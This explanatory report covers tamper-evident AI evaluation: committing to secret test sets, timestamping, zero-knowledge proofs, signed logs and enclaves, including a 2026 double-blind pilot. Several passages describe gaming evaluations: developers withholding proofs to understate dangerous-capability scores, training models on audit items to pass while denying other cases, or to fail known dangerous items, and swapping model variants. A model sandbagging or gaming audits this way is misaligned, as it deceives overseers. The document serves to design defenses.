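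An evaluator could keep the check private and limit how often people use it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that people can check solutions to the open problems in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions, only by buying access to its private checker. A private checker can count guesses, but its users have to trust whoever runs it. Encryption is another option when the secret only has to last a short time. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten research questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later. Without the key, nobody could use the encrypted file to confirm a guess. Hashes couldn't have graded those questions, because the answers were proofs, and two correct proofs can look quite different.

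If the worry is contamination and the answers are harmless, the publisher can make cheating detectable instead. *CapBencher* describes giving each question several correct answers and randomly choosing one as the reference answer. With two equally good answers to each of 1,000 questions, even a perfect model should score about 500. A score of 600 would be more than six standard deviations higher, strong evidence that the model had seen the answer key. This wouldn't make a weapons test safe to publish, because any correct answer could help an attacker.

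### P4Bench and answers that need no key

*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) also publishes the problems and keeps the answers private, but it uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of hashed answers. Whoever runs a model submits a proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can verify the proof without learning the answer.

A zero-knowledge proof involves a public input x, a secret w (the witness) and a relation R that a computer can check quickly. The prover convinces others that she knows a w for which R(x, w) holds, and they learn nothing else about w. In P4Bench, x is the problem and w is the answer. Its proofs are zk-SNARKs, which are short and require no interaction between the prover and the verifier, so a developer can post one publicly.

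The benchmark has two kinds of task:

- Boolean satisfiability asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)", one answer is A true, B false and C true.
- The discrete logarithm problem, which also protects Pedersen commitments, asks for an exponent. For example, which x makes 3^x leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 17? The answer is 4, since 3^4 = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13.

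These tasks suit the method because anyone can check an answer from the problem alone, by substituting the values into the formula or raising 3 to the fourth power, so there is no answer key to leak and no dispute about spelling. Guessers can check answers too, but the publisher controls how many possible answers there are. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, and a capable model can't narrow them to a shortlist by knowing facts about the subject.

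The check must also take little computation to prove. The prover has to write it as an arithmetic circuit, a list of algebraic constraints, and the work grows with the number of constraints, as *SettleFL* (2026) explains. Checking a formula takes a few constraints for each clause, and checking an exponent takes a few multiplications for each of its binary digits. Zhao and colleagues report that generating and verifying the proofs is practical and that the tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones.

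Proving that a formula has no solution is harder, because no single assignment can prove that all the others fail. The prover must instead hide an entire logical refutation inside the proof. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes a working method, ZKUNSAT, which is slower than checking the refutation openly.

A valid proof shows that the submitter knows an answer, but not that a model found it. A person or an ordinary satisfiability program could have found the answer, and ruling that out takes a separate and much more demanding proof about the model's run. The method also cannot prove failure. A developer who wants its model to look harmless can withhold some of its proofs, so the number of valid proofs sets only a lower limit on what the developer can solve. That is enough to catch a developer who exaggerates a mathematics score. In a test of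 dangerous abilities, the developer has more reason to understate the score, and P4Bench does not prevent this. Bricman admits that hashmarking lets a developer misreport its score in either direction.

### Which dangerous subjects would fit

P4Bench's method works only for questions whose answers a computer can check. Some hacking tasks qualify, such as recovering the key of a deliberately weakened cipher or finding an input that crashes a given program. The evaluator could write the target program so that publishing the question doesn't point attackers to a flaw in real software. For a large program, though, the circuit would have to reproduce every step of the run, and the proof could require a great deal of computation. No comparable calculation can check whether a laboratory procedure would work.

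Hashmarking could cover some chemistry and biology, but only facts with one standard name or notation. It can't grade an explanation of why an experiment failed, because experts could word a good explanation in many ways. A hashmark on weapons would therefore mostly test recall, and a model's score might not reflect how much useful practical help the model could give.

The questions can also be hazardous, because they show which details experts consider important. Bricman cites a report that terrorists took up biological weapons only after their enemies had repeatedly said how easy such weapons were to make. Conspicuously hiding the answers might also attract people to them.

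Bricman suggests adding many harmless questions as false leads, though this makes the score somewhat less meaningful. If only 100 of the institute's 1,000 questions concern anything dangerous, a model could get 900 right while missing all of the dangerous ones, or get only those 100 right. Bricman considers such extremes very unlikely. The institute could guard against them by committing to a secret list of the 100 in January and later reporting the score on those alone. But a reader with the relevant training would probably recognise many of the dangerous questions without the list.

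Bricman also suggests encrypting later questions with a key made from the answers to earlier ones, so that only someone who already knows part of the subject can read further. The opening questions would still be public, and people would concentrate on guessing their answers. A model that missed one opening answer would also get no score on the rest, even if it could have answered them all. For questions that are dangerous to read, the institute would do better to commit to the whole set and show it only to auditors.

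## How a timestamp proves when the test set existed

By January, the institute in the running example has computed one 32-byte root from its 1,000 items and their scoring rules. The root fixes the contents but doesn't show when it was computed. If the institute had computed it in April, after seeing the model's results, nobody could tell from the root alone. The institute therefore needs a timestamp, which is evidence from outside the institute that the root existed by a certain time.

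### Dates that the evaluator controls

The institute could post the root on its website, but it can edit that page, including the date. A visitor or a web archive that saved a copy in January could prove when the root appeared, but the institute can't count on anyone having saved one.

Many AI researchers use git, the standard software for tracking changes to files. Each saved version includes the hash of the version before it, so changing an old version changes all the later hashes, and anyone with an earlier copy would notice. But the dates come from the author's computer, and git lets the author set them to anything. An institute that kept its files private until April could build a history with January dates in an afternoon. If it had uploaded the files to a hosting company in January, the company's record of the upload would be independent evidence of the date, as long as the company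 kept the record and would share it.

Some papers from 2026 still rely on git to show when a file existed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) examines whether models can reason about invented laws of physics. Before the experiments, Zhang put the predictions, prompts and pass criteria in one file, wrote the file's SHA-256 hash in its header and marked that version with a git tag. A script recomputes the hash at every change and rejects the file if it doesn't match. This stops a colleague from quietly loosening a criterion, but the owner of the files could still replace the criteria, the hash and the tag together.

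In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) used software that blocks the download of the test data until they have uploaded a git tag for their protocol. They call this "a mechanical guard rather than a promise", but the software runs on their own computers and they could remove the guard. Both methods help honest researchers stay disciplined, but neither would persuade a developer who already suspects the institute of cheating.

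### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the example of a laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries in order on sewn-in pages and leaves no page blank, so there is no room to insert an entry later. Haber and Stornetta wanted the same protection for digital files, which people can alter without leaving a trace.

In the simplest workable design, a client sends the hash of a document to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The service never sees the document and doesn't have to keep records, but it could still sign a false date to help a client.

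To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta linked each certificate to the one before it. The service answers request number n with a signed certificate:

`C(n) = (n, time, client, hash, L(n))`

The link L(n) contains the time, client and hash from request n − 1, together with a hash of the previous link. After request n + 1 comes in, the service also tells the client behind request n who made the new request.

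Suppose the institute's root was request 5,000 in January. In April, the institute and the service agree to replace it with a different root and keep the January date. The replacement wouldn't match the signed certificate that client 5,001 already holds, which contains the original root. A sceptic can ask client 5,001 for that certificate, then ask client 5,002 for the next one, and so on for as many clients as she likes. The service can't give a certificate a future date either, because the certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet.

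The service's one remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of clients longer than any sceptic would check. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash selects k witnesses from a public directory, and each of them signs the hash and the date. To get a false date signed, the author needs a document whose hash selects only people willing to lie. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory would lie, finding one takes about (1/ε)^k attempts. With one liar in ten and 20 witnesses, that is 10^20 attempts. Even if nine in ten would lie, using about 440 witnesses would require about as many attempts.

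In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) made the fake chain much harder to pass off as real. They combined everyone's hashes in a tree, like the one the institute built from its items, and suggested printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries keep old newspapers, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. Each participant keeps the document and the hashes on its path to the root.

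The two common methods today each use part of this work. RFC 3161 tokens are signed but don't have to be linked. OpenTimestamps uses the tree and publishes its root in the Bitcoin blockchain instead of a newspaper.

### RFC 3161 tokens

RFC 3161 is the internet standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The institute would use it as follows:

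1. It writes a short public statement containing the root and the encoding rules, and computes the statement's SHA-256 hash. It sends this hash to a timestamping authority with the name of the hash function and a large random number, called a nonce.
2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash in any other way.
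3. The authority returns a token that contains the hash, the time, a serial number and the nonce. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The institute checks the signature, the hash and the nonce. A matching nonce shows that the token answers this request and is not a copy of an old reply. The institute then publishes the token and the statement.
5. The following year, an auditor recomputes the root from the items and compares it with the one in the statement. She hashes the statement, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature.

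The auditor can do all of this offline if she has the authority's certificate, which ties the public key to the authority, and the records that show whether anyone had revoked the certificate.

The token can include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 12:00:00 and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01. A reader can generally tell which of two tokens with that accuracy came first only if their times differ by more than two seconds.

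The authority learns little, because it receives only a hash and the request doesn't have to identify the sender. Adams and colleagues note that two tokens for the same data contain the same hash, so an observer can guess that they belong together. This does no harm here, since the institute publishes the root anyway.

The main weakness is that the authority can sign any date it likes, and so can anyone who steals its key. The standard doesn't require tokens to be linked to other clients' requests, so nothing in a backdated token would reveal the fraud. The institute can reduce the risk by getting tokens from two unrelated authorities.

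In the European Union, the institute can also buy a "qualified" timestamp under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014. Only providers approved by a national supervisor can issue one. Courts must presume that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate and that the data has not changed since, so anyone who disputes this has to supply the evidence. Courts can't reject an ordinary timestamp just because it is electronic or not qualified, but the presumption doesn't apply to it. A qualified timestamp can use the same RFC 3161 format as an ordinary one.

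### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

Bitcoin records its transactions in a public chain of blocks, and thousands of computers keep copies. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, and adding a block takes an enormous amount of computation. To change a block from January, a forger would have to redo the computation for that block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks.

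OpenTimestamps is a free system that uses this chain to date files. Todd, the programmer who created it, wanted to remove the need for a trusted authority. It works in five steps:

1. The institute's software sends the hash of its public statement to several public servers, called calendars. The example in OpenTimestamps' own instructions uses three.
2. About a second later, the institute has a small proof file. The proof is still pending, which means that it rests on the calendars' promise to record the hash.
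3. Each calendar combines the hashes it has received in a tree and puts the root in one Bitcoin transaction. One transaction can cover any number of files, which keeps the service free.
4. A few hours later, when a block includes the transaction, the institute runs the command `ots upgrade`. This adds the hashes that lead from the institute's statement to the block.
5. An auditor repeats those hashes and compares the result with the block. She no longer needs the calendars. She can use her own copy of the Bitcoin chain, or trust a website that displays it.

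The fourth step is easy to forget. Auto Archiver's *OpenTimestamps Enricher*, a guide for people who preserve web pages as evidence, treats a proof as pending until Bitcoin has confirmed it and gives the command for upgrading it. If a calendar shut down before the institute upgraded its proof, the institute might have only the calendar's promise.

OpenTimestamps is also less precise than a signed token. Confirmation takes hours, and whoever produces a Bitcoin block sets its time. The network's rules allow that time to be up to about two hours ahead of other computers' clocks. Precision to within three days would be enough for the running example, but the imprecision matters when events are close together. In *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, Todd (2016) asked other Bitcoin developers to review a scheme for using block times as evidence.

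| | RFC 3161 token | Completed OpenTimestamps proof |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Often a second or better | A few hours |
| Cost | Free from some authorities, while others charge | Free |
| What the service learns | A hash, and possibly who sent it | A hash, and possibly who sent it |
| What the auditor must trust | The authority, and its protection of its key | That nobody can rewrite the Bitcoin chain |
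| What the auditor needs later | The authority's certificate and revocation records | The Bitcoin chain |

The institute commits in January and tests the model in March, so either method is precise enough. The institute should use both, because both are cheap and they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### Proving that the items are new

Casatta (2016) defined a timestamp as proof that a message existed before some point in time, and added, "That's all it proves." The institute's January timestamp would be genuine even if the institute had written the items three years earlier, used them on a dozen models and let some of them leak. If the institute then presented the items as new, people would underestimate the risk of contamination.

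To show that a file is no older than a certain date, its author has to include something nobody could have known before then. Kidnappers photograph hostages with the day's newspaper for the same reason. A digital file can include a value from a randomness beacon, a public service that emits unpredictable random values on a fixed schedule. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) traces the idea of such a beacon to the computer scientist Michael Rabin. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes a signed value, called a pulse, every minute.

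Suppose the institute copies the pulse from noon on January 12 into the tree leaf that lists the contents. It then computes the root and gets an RFC 3161 token for it at 5 p.m. Nobody knew the pulse before noon, so the institute must have computed the root between noon and 5 p.m.

However, this dates only the root, not the items. The institute could add the same pulse to a set of three-year-old items and get an equally good proof. Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that a timestamp can rule out both earlier and later dates for a document only if it is part of the event that creates the document. Their example was a telephone switch that can't process a call without information from the previous call.

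For a test set, this means the pulse has to affect the content of the items. In December, the institute could commit to a program that generates hacking exercises. In January, it would run the program with the noon pulse as its input, so that the pulse determined the secret keys, the file names and the position of the planted flaw. Auditors could later rerun the program and check that it produced the same exercises. If the developer had timestamped a hash of its finished model before noon, that model couldn't have trained on those exercises. It could still have trained on similar ones, or on the program if that had leaked.

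This doesn't work for a question that an expert writes about why a laboratory experiment failed. The institute could show auditors its contracts and correspondence with the experts, but that evidence is much weaker.

The proof also depends on the beacon's values being unpredictable. If a beacon runs on one trusted machine, its owner can predict or influence future values, as *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* points out, and so can anyone who breaks into the machine. *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* argues that an operator can never fully convince outsiders that it didn't know the values long beforehand. If the institute had known the values in advance, it could have prepared its file in 2025 and made it look as if it dated from January 2026.

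The institute can protect itself against this suspicion by including values from several independent beacons, since a cheat would need to know all of them in advance. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a beacon that mixes in values from drand, which several organisations run jointly, and obtains an RFC 3161 token for the result. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) describes a design that attaches a mathematical proof to every pulse. Under its assumptions, someone who knows all the earlier pulses still has almost no chance of guessing the next one.

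### A study that committed before its random draw

Researchers can also use a beacon pulse that comes after a commitment. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM ...*, had two language models turn written descriptions of psychological theories into sets of equations. The study tested whether the models' equations would agree more closely if the descriptions were labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. The experiment had 16 blocks, and a random bit for each block decided which format went in which of its two slots. The results did not support the hypothesis.

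Readers of such a study might suspect that the researcher saw the random assignment and then adjusted the analysis to suit it. To rule this out, Panossian sealed the analysis plan and the software on August 7, 2026. The RFC 3161 token for the seal has a time of 17:33:22 UTC. Panossian also sent the seal's hash to three OpenTimestamps calendars. The seal named one future pulse of the NIST beacon, which NIST published at 19:28:00, 1 hour and 54 minutes later. The study's software then computed:

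`assignment = SHA-256(label, hash of the seal, pulse)`

The first 16 bits of the result determine the assignment. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because the seal's hash and the pulse are public. The seal's hash is one of the inputs, so a researcher who changed the plan afterwards would get a different assignment.

OpenTimestamps alone could not have reliably shown this order of events, because its proofs are precise only to within a few hours and the events were less than two hours apart. The RFC 3161 token supplied the exact time, and the Bitcoin proofs later added evidence that didn't depend on the timestamping authority's honesty. When Panossian checked the study's 76 OpenTimestamps proofs, 71 had been anchored in Bitcoin blocks, and the other five had been created that day.

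The pulse shows that the plan came before the random draw, but not how old the plan was, because the seal came first. To prove that the seal was also new, a researcher would have to include an earlier pulse in it. Test-set auditors can similarly use a later pulse to choose a sample of items that the institute couldn't have predicted when it committed.

Panossian's seal was the fourth attempt. A software error ended the first, and the computer went to sleep during the second. In the third, the models had answered all 320 requests when a check showed that the next program couldn't run, so Panossian abandoned it before computing any results. The paper reports these earlier attempts, but the timestamps on the final seal would not have revealed them. Finding undisclosed attempts requires something like a public log of registrations.

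### Keeping the evidence valid for years

In Panossian's study, the certificate for the NIST beacon's signing key expired on September 4, 2026, four weeks after the seal. A signature made before the expiry is still genuine, but a later auditor needs evidence that it existed while the certificate was valid. The same is true of signatures from timestamping authorities. The institute should save the certificates and revocation records in January, because the authority may not offer them years later.

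An authority may also revoke its certificate. According to Adams and colleagues, tokens signed before the revocation remain valid if the key was retired without being stolen and the revocation notice gives the reason. If the notice omits the reason, auditors must treat all tokens signed with that key as invalid. If the key was stolen, they can't trust any token signed with it, because the thief could have backdated a new one. A complete log of the tokens the authority issued might help them tell genuine tokens from backdated ones, and a token from another authority would still be valid.

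Signature methods also become weaker with age. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and many older systems used 1,024-bit numbers. In 2007, Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard (RFC 4998), gave 2008 as an example end date for keys of that size. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number of the kind RSA uses. Anyone who recovered an authority's old key could sign a backdated token today, so the institute should check that its authority uses a longer key or a different method.

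Haber and Stornetta noted that broken cryptography does more damage to timestamps than to payments. Payments that went through before the break remain valid, but people may start to doubt every timestamp that relied on the broken method. Renewing the evidence while the old method is still secure avoids this problem.

Suppose the institute has to keep its items secret for 15 years. In 2030, it can hash its January token and get a new token for that hash from an authority with a stronger key. The new token proves that the old one existed in 2030, when nobody could yet forge it. The institute repeats this before the 2030 token becomes weak. At the end, an auditor checks that each token was still valid when the next one replaced it, and that the last is valid now. RFC 4998 calls this timestamp renewal. Renewal doesn't require access to the items, so anyone with a copy of the public token can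 do it, even if the institute has closed.

A weakness in the hash function needs a different procedure, in which the new timestamp covers the document as well as the old certificate. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing only the certificate, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this the following year. The certificate contains the document's old hash, so if somebody learned to make a different document with the same hash, the renewed certificate would fit both. The RFC 4998 term for renewing both is hash-tree renewal, and software such as Bouncy Castle's `ERSEvidenceRecord` class supports both procedures.

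Hash-tree renewal requires the institute to compute a new root from the secret items, their salts and the old evidence, then get a timestamp for it. Outsiders can't check that the new root covers the same items until the institute opens it. If the institute also published a SHA3-256 root in January, it can delay renewal, as long as at least one of its timestamps doesn't depend on SHA-256 either. An OpenTimestamps proof wouldn't qualify, because Bitcoin uses SHA-256.

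Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two sets of evidence that use different authorities, hash functions and signature methods. Using two authorities may not be enough, because many authorities use the same signature method and a flaw in it would affect them all.

They also warn against relying on a timestamp for an encrypted file. With some encryption methods, a person can later choose a different key that decrypts the same file to different text. An institute that timestamped only an encrypted copy of its test set might therefore be able to show auditors a different set. It should commit to the readable items, as in the running example, and treat any encrypted copy as a backup.

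## Linking the committed test set to the evaluation that was run

The January timestamp proves that the institute had its 1,000 items and scoring rules before it tested the model, but not that it used them. In March it could have given the model 1,000 other questions and recorded the score from those. When the auditors opened the January commitment the following year, they would find a carefully written test set that matched the root and have no reason to suspect a switch.

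*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a system for testing models on private data, addresses an attack in which a dishonest owner can commit to a good test set and show it to auditors, but run a poor one. To prevent this, *TRUCE* gives the auditors and the developer the same commitment and requires proof during the test that the items going into the model are the committed ones.

The institute in the running example could also run the right items on the wrong model, or run them five times and keep one result.

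### What the record has to tie together

A score depends on the test set, the model, the settings and the grading. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives some of this information for its own results. It names the model as `gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview` and, unless it notes otherwise, allows one attempt per question with default sampling settings and high thinking. These details help a reader who wants to repeat the test, but a developer can later change the default settings or which model the name refers to. A hash of the weights, the numbers that training produces, would identify one exact model.

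The exact version matters because developers make many versions of a model. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer could submit a cautious variant for a safety test and release a different one under the same name.

| Part | How to fix it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test set and scoring rules | The institute's salted, timestamped commitment | Before the institute sees any of the model's answers |
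| Model | The developer's hash of the weights and the code that runs them | Before the developer learns anything about the items |
| Settings | A public list of the sampling settings, instructions, tools, length limit and number of attempts | Before the first question |
| Outputs | A salted commitment to every response, including errors and refusals | Before anyone grades them |
| Score | A signed result that names the other four | After grading |

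The deadline for outputs is easy to overlook. Without it, an institute could grade several runs before choosing which one to record, and may well get the result it wants. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run gives somewhat different answers, and a model that averages 49% will sometimes reach 50%.

### Fixing the model before the developer sees the items

The deadline for the model guards against a problem that Luck and colleagues found in published audit schemes, where a company that knew the audit data could prepare a model to pass. In one version of their attack, an insurance company wants a model that denies nearly every claim but looks accurate. It trains the model on the audit cases with their correct answers, together with many slightly altered copies labelled "deny". The model then gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else. The company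 can truthfully prove that it trained the model correctly on this data and that the model gave those answers.

Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably expose the trick. The company can add more copies of the audit cases until a standard statistical test finds no difference. The attack also works when the company knows only part of the audit data. Luck and colleagues demonstrated the attack mainly on decision trees, which are much simpler models than chatbots. Their preliminary experiments suggest variants work on neural networks. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would instead train the model to fail the known items.

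Their remedy has three steps. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test data at random, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on it. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, and let the auditor accept any model whose measured error on n random items is at most t + δ. The chance of accepting a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is then at most:

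`2e^(−2nδ²)`

The same limit applies to the chance of rejecting a model whose true error is t or less. With 10,000 items and δ = 0.02, the limit is about 0.0007.

The institute has only 1,000 items, so it would need δ of about 0.062 to keep the chance below 0.001. With a measured rate of 40%, the true success rate would then likely be between roughly 34% and 46%, still under the threshold. This calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of all the questions that matter, but experts chose them, so the range may be too narrow.

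Luck and colleagues want the model fixed before the auditor draws the test data, but the institute fixed its test set two months before the test. The two rules are compatible because the January commitment is hiding, meaning the developer learns nothing about the items from it. The developer can still publish its model's hash on March 1, before the institute sends the first item on March 2. Neither side can then adapt the model or the test set to the other, provided the items stayed secret until March.

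That works only once if the March test sends the items to the developer's servers, because the developer can then fit its next model to them. Luck and colleagues think a secure audit is unlikely when an auditor reuses data that the developer has largely learned. The institute would therefore need new items for the next model or a way to run the test without revealing its items.

### Signed logs and committed transcripts

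The cheapest way to tie the run to the January commitment is to keep a record that auditors can check later. It could work like this:

1. The institute's software sends each item to the developer's server with the agreed settings.
2. The server returns the response with a digital signature that covers the request, the settings, the response, the model's hash and a running number.
3. When all 1,000 responses are in, the institute combines the signed records in a Merkle tree and timestamps the root before anyone grades them.
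4. The following year, the auditors open both commitments. They check that the requests contain the January items, verify the signatures and regrade the responses under the January rules.

If the institute had used other questions, the requests wouldn't match the January items. The institute couldn't invent responses, because it doesn't have the developer's signing key. Gaps in the running numbers would suggest that it had left out an earlier run.

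But the developer could sign one model's hash while running another, and the institute and the developer could fake the whole log together. The developer also receives every item in readable form. A log is therefore most useful when the two distrust each other and the items don't have to stay secret from the developer.

*Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (Ma, 2026) uses part of this method. The paper tests a way to improve the boxes that an AI model draws around objects in images, and gives the SHA-256 hash of the predictions file behind each main result. Earlier in the project, a draft had used the wrong file as the baseline, and an archived run had the same label as a different experiment. The hashes let readers trace a score to one exact file. They don't show that the named model produced the file, or that the file existed before Ma knew the score.

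Auditors who have the model's weights can also rerun some of the items. Ma ran 128 inputs on three graphics cards, with random sampling switched off, and got identical boxes on all three for every input. A test with random sampling wouldn't repeat so exactly, and auditors might only be able to check that the new score was close to the old one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of the run

P4Bench used zero-knowledge proofs to show that somebody knew a correct answer. A larger proof can cover the model's entire calculation and show that a model with a given hash produced that answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate this across many kinds of model.

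The software translates the model into a list of algebraic constraints. The developer runs the model on each test question as usual, saves the input and output, and later computes a proof that the model with that hash produces that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Another proof can combine these proofs and reveal only the total score.

In the basic design, the questions are public. For a private test set, South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the set and hiding the inputs and outputs inside the combined proof. In the running example, the proof would show that the model matching the developer's March hash scored 40% on the items committed under the January root. This would require neither a signed log nor trust in a chip manufacturer.

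The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. In the 2024 experiments, one proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. At that speed, 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine, and 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take almost 18 years. The developer could divide the work among many machines, and newer software may be much faster. But proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations in the model, and a model with a trillion parameters is four million times as large as the one in the experiments.

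South and colleagues also suggest producing proofs only when someone asks for them. The developer would save the data from the March run, and the auditors could later choose 20 responses for the developer to prove. This check would almost certainly catch a developer that had swapped the model for the whole run, but it would probably miss one that had changed only ten of the 1,000 responses.

Another problem is that whoever computes the proof needs both the weights and the items. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the institute doesn't want to hand over its items.

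Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting two parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data secret. Rajore and colleagues tried it on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each item took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds on an ordinary machine, and the two sides had to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data for 5,153 items. The fastest systems of this kind also assume that both parties follow the protocol. They would hide the institute's items but wouldn't stop the institute from entering a different set, so it would still have to prove that its input matched the commitment.

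### Running only the committed set in an enclave

A secure enclave does the same job with far less computation. In the same experiments, running Llama 2 in an enclave took about 1% longer than running it on an ordinary machine.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it. As each layer of software loads, the system records its hash. The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce a report called an attestation. Before sending any data, a user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software she expects.

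She can't learn what the software does from its hash. For that she needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Otherwise she knows that the software hasn't changed, but not whether it is safe to use.

Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave makes a zero-knowledge proof unnecessary. The institute gives it the commitment and the opening, and the enclave uses the test set it has just checked. For the running example, the program would do the following:

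1. It receives the encrypted weights from the developer and compares their hash with the one the developer published.
2. It receives the items and salts from the institute, recomputes the January root, and stops if the result differs.
3. It runs each item once with the agreed settings and grades the responses with the committed grader code.
4. It signs a statement containing the root, the model's hash, the settings, a commitment to the responses and the score.

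If human experts have to grade the responses, the program can commit to the responses before sending them out encrypted, and the auditors can check the grading later.

This works only if the program includes the comparison in step 2. An attestation identifies the software that ran, so if that software doesn't check the January root, the attestation proves nothing about which items the software received.

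### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which Google could not see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator could not see the weights of Google's model. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), calls the pilot the first use of this technology to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's secret test.

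Google supplied the model and the cloud computer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, was the evaluator. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, provided the questions. PySyft, software written by the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the exchange. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material. They ran GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

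The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. According to Trask and colleagues, no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in a Google Cloud machine whose main memory was encrypted by an Intel processor. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

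1. The developer collects its weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator collects its questions and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts and pays for the enclave. This party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test for practice.
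5. Each party uploads its code and secret material, and may redact parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. Software checks that the redacted parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the parties chose in advance.

The sixth step deals with a problem that encryption can't solve. Google's code contains trade secrets, but AVERI needs to know that the code won't copy AVERI's questions and send them elsewhere. AVERI doesn't have to read the lines Google hides if those lines can only call ordinary mathematical functions.

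The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components was too much work, so some of Google's own code remained. AVERI accepted that it could neither inspect all of this code nor restrict all of it to the agreed list. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact operating-system files, because building them requires private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

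These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud company that owned the computer and the developer that AVERI's questions had to stay secret from. An enclave normally protects a customer unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. There is no sign that Google misused its position, but AVERI had to trust it more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

The technical report describes hashes of the software but no published hash or timestamp of the questions. The announcements by Isaac and colleagues and OpenMined don't mention one either. If AVERI showed auditors a set of AILuminate questions next year, the auditors couldn't use these documents to check that it was the set used in August. The technical report refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and to the hazard definitions of version 1.4 in another. Both may be correct, but a published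 hash would have identified the exact set.

The enclave also didn't verify the grading. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff assessed them. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model, as MINT Research notes. The omission is reasonable for a pilot meant to show that the two sides could keep their secrets. To connect a later test to a dated commitment, the evaluator would only have to publish a root beforehand and add a few lines of code to the enclave program. That is little work compared with what the pilot needed. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review were the main burden, and they put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA's measurements.

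A second run used Singapore's AI safety institute as the evaluator, with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

### Whether the model had already seen the items

Neither the January timestamp nor even a perfect enclave run in March can show that the items were new to the model, since they could have leaked before or after the timestamp. Comparing the test set's date with the model's training date isn't enough either. Rajore and colleagues note that this check misses later updates to the model and items that reached the developer through its API, the interface through which other people's software queries the model.

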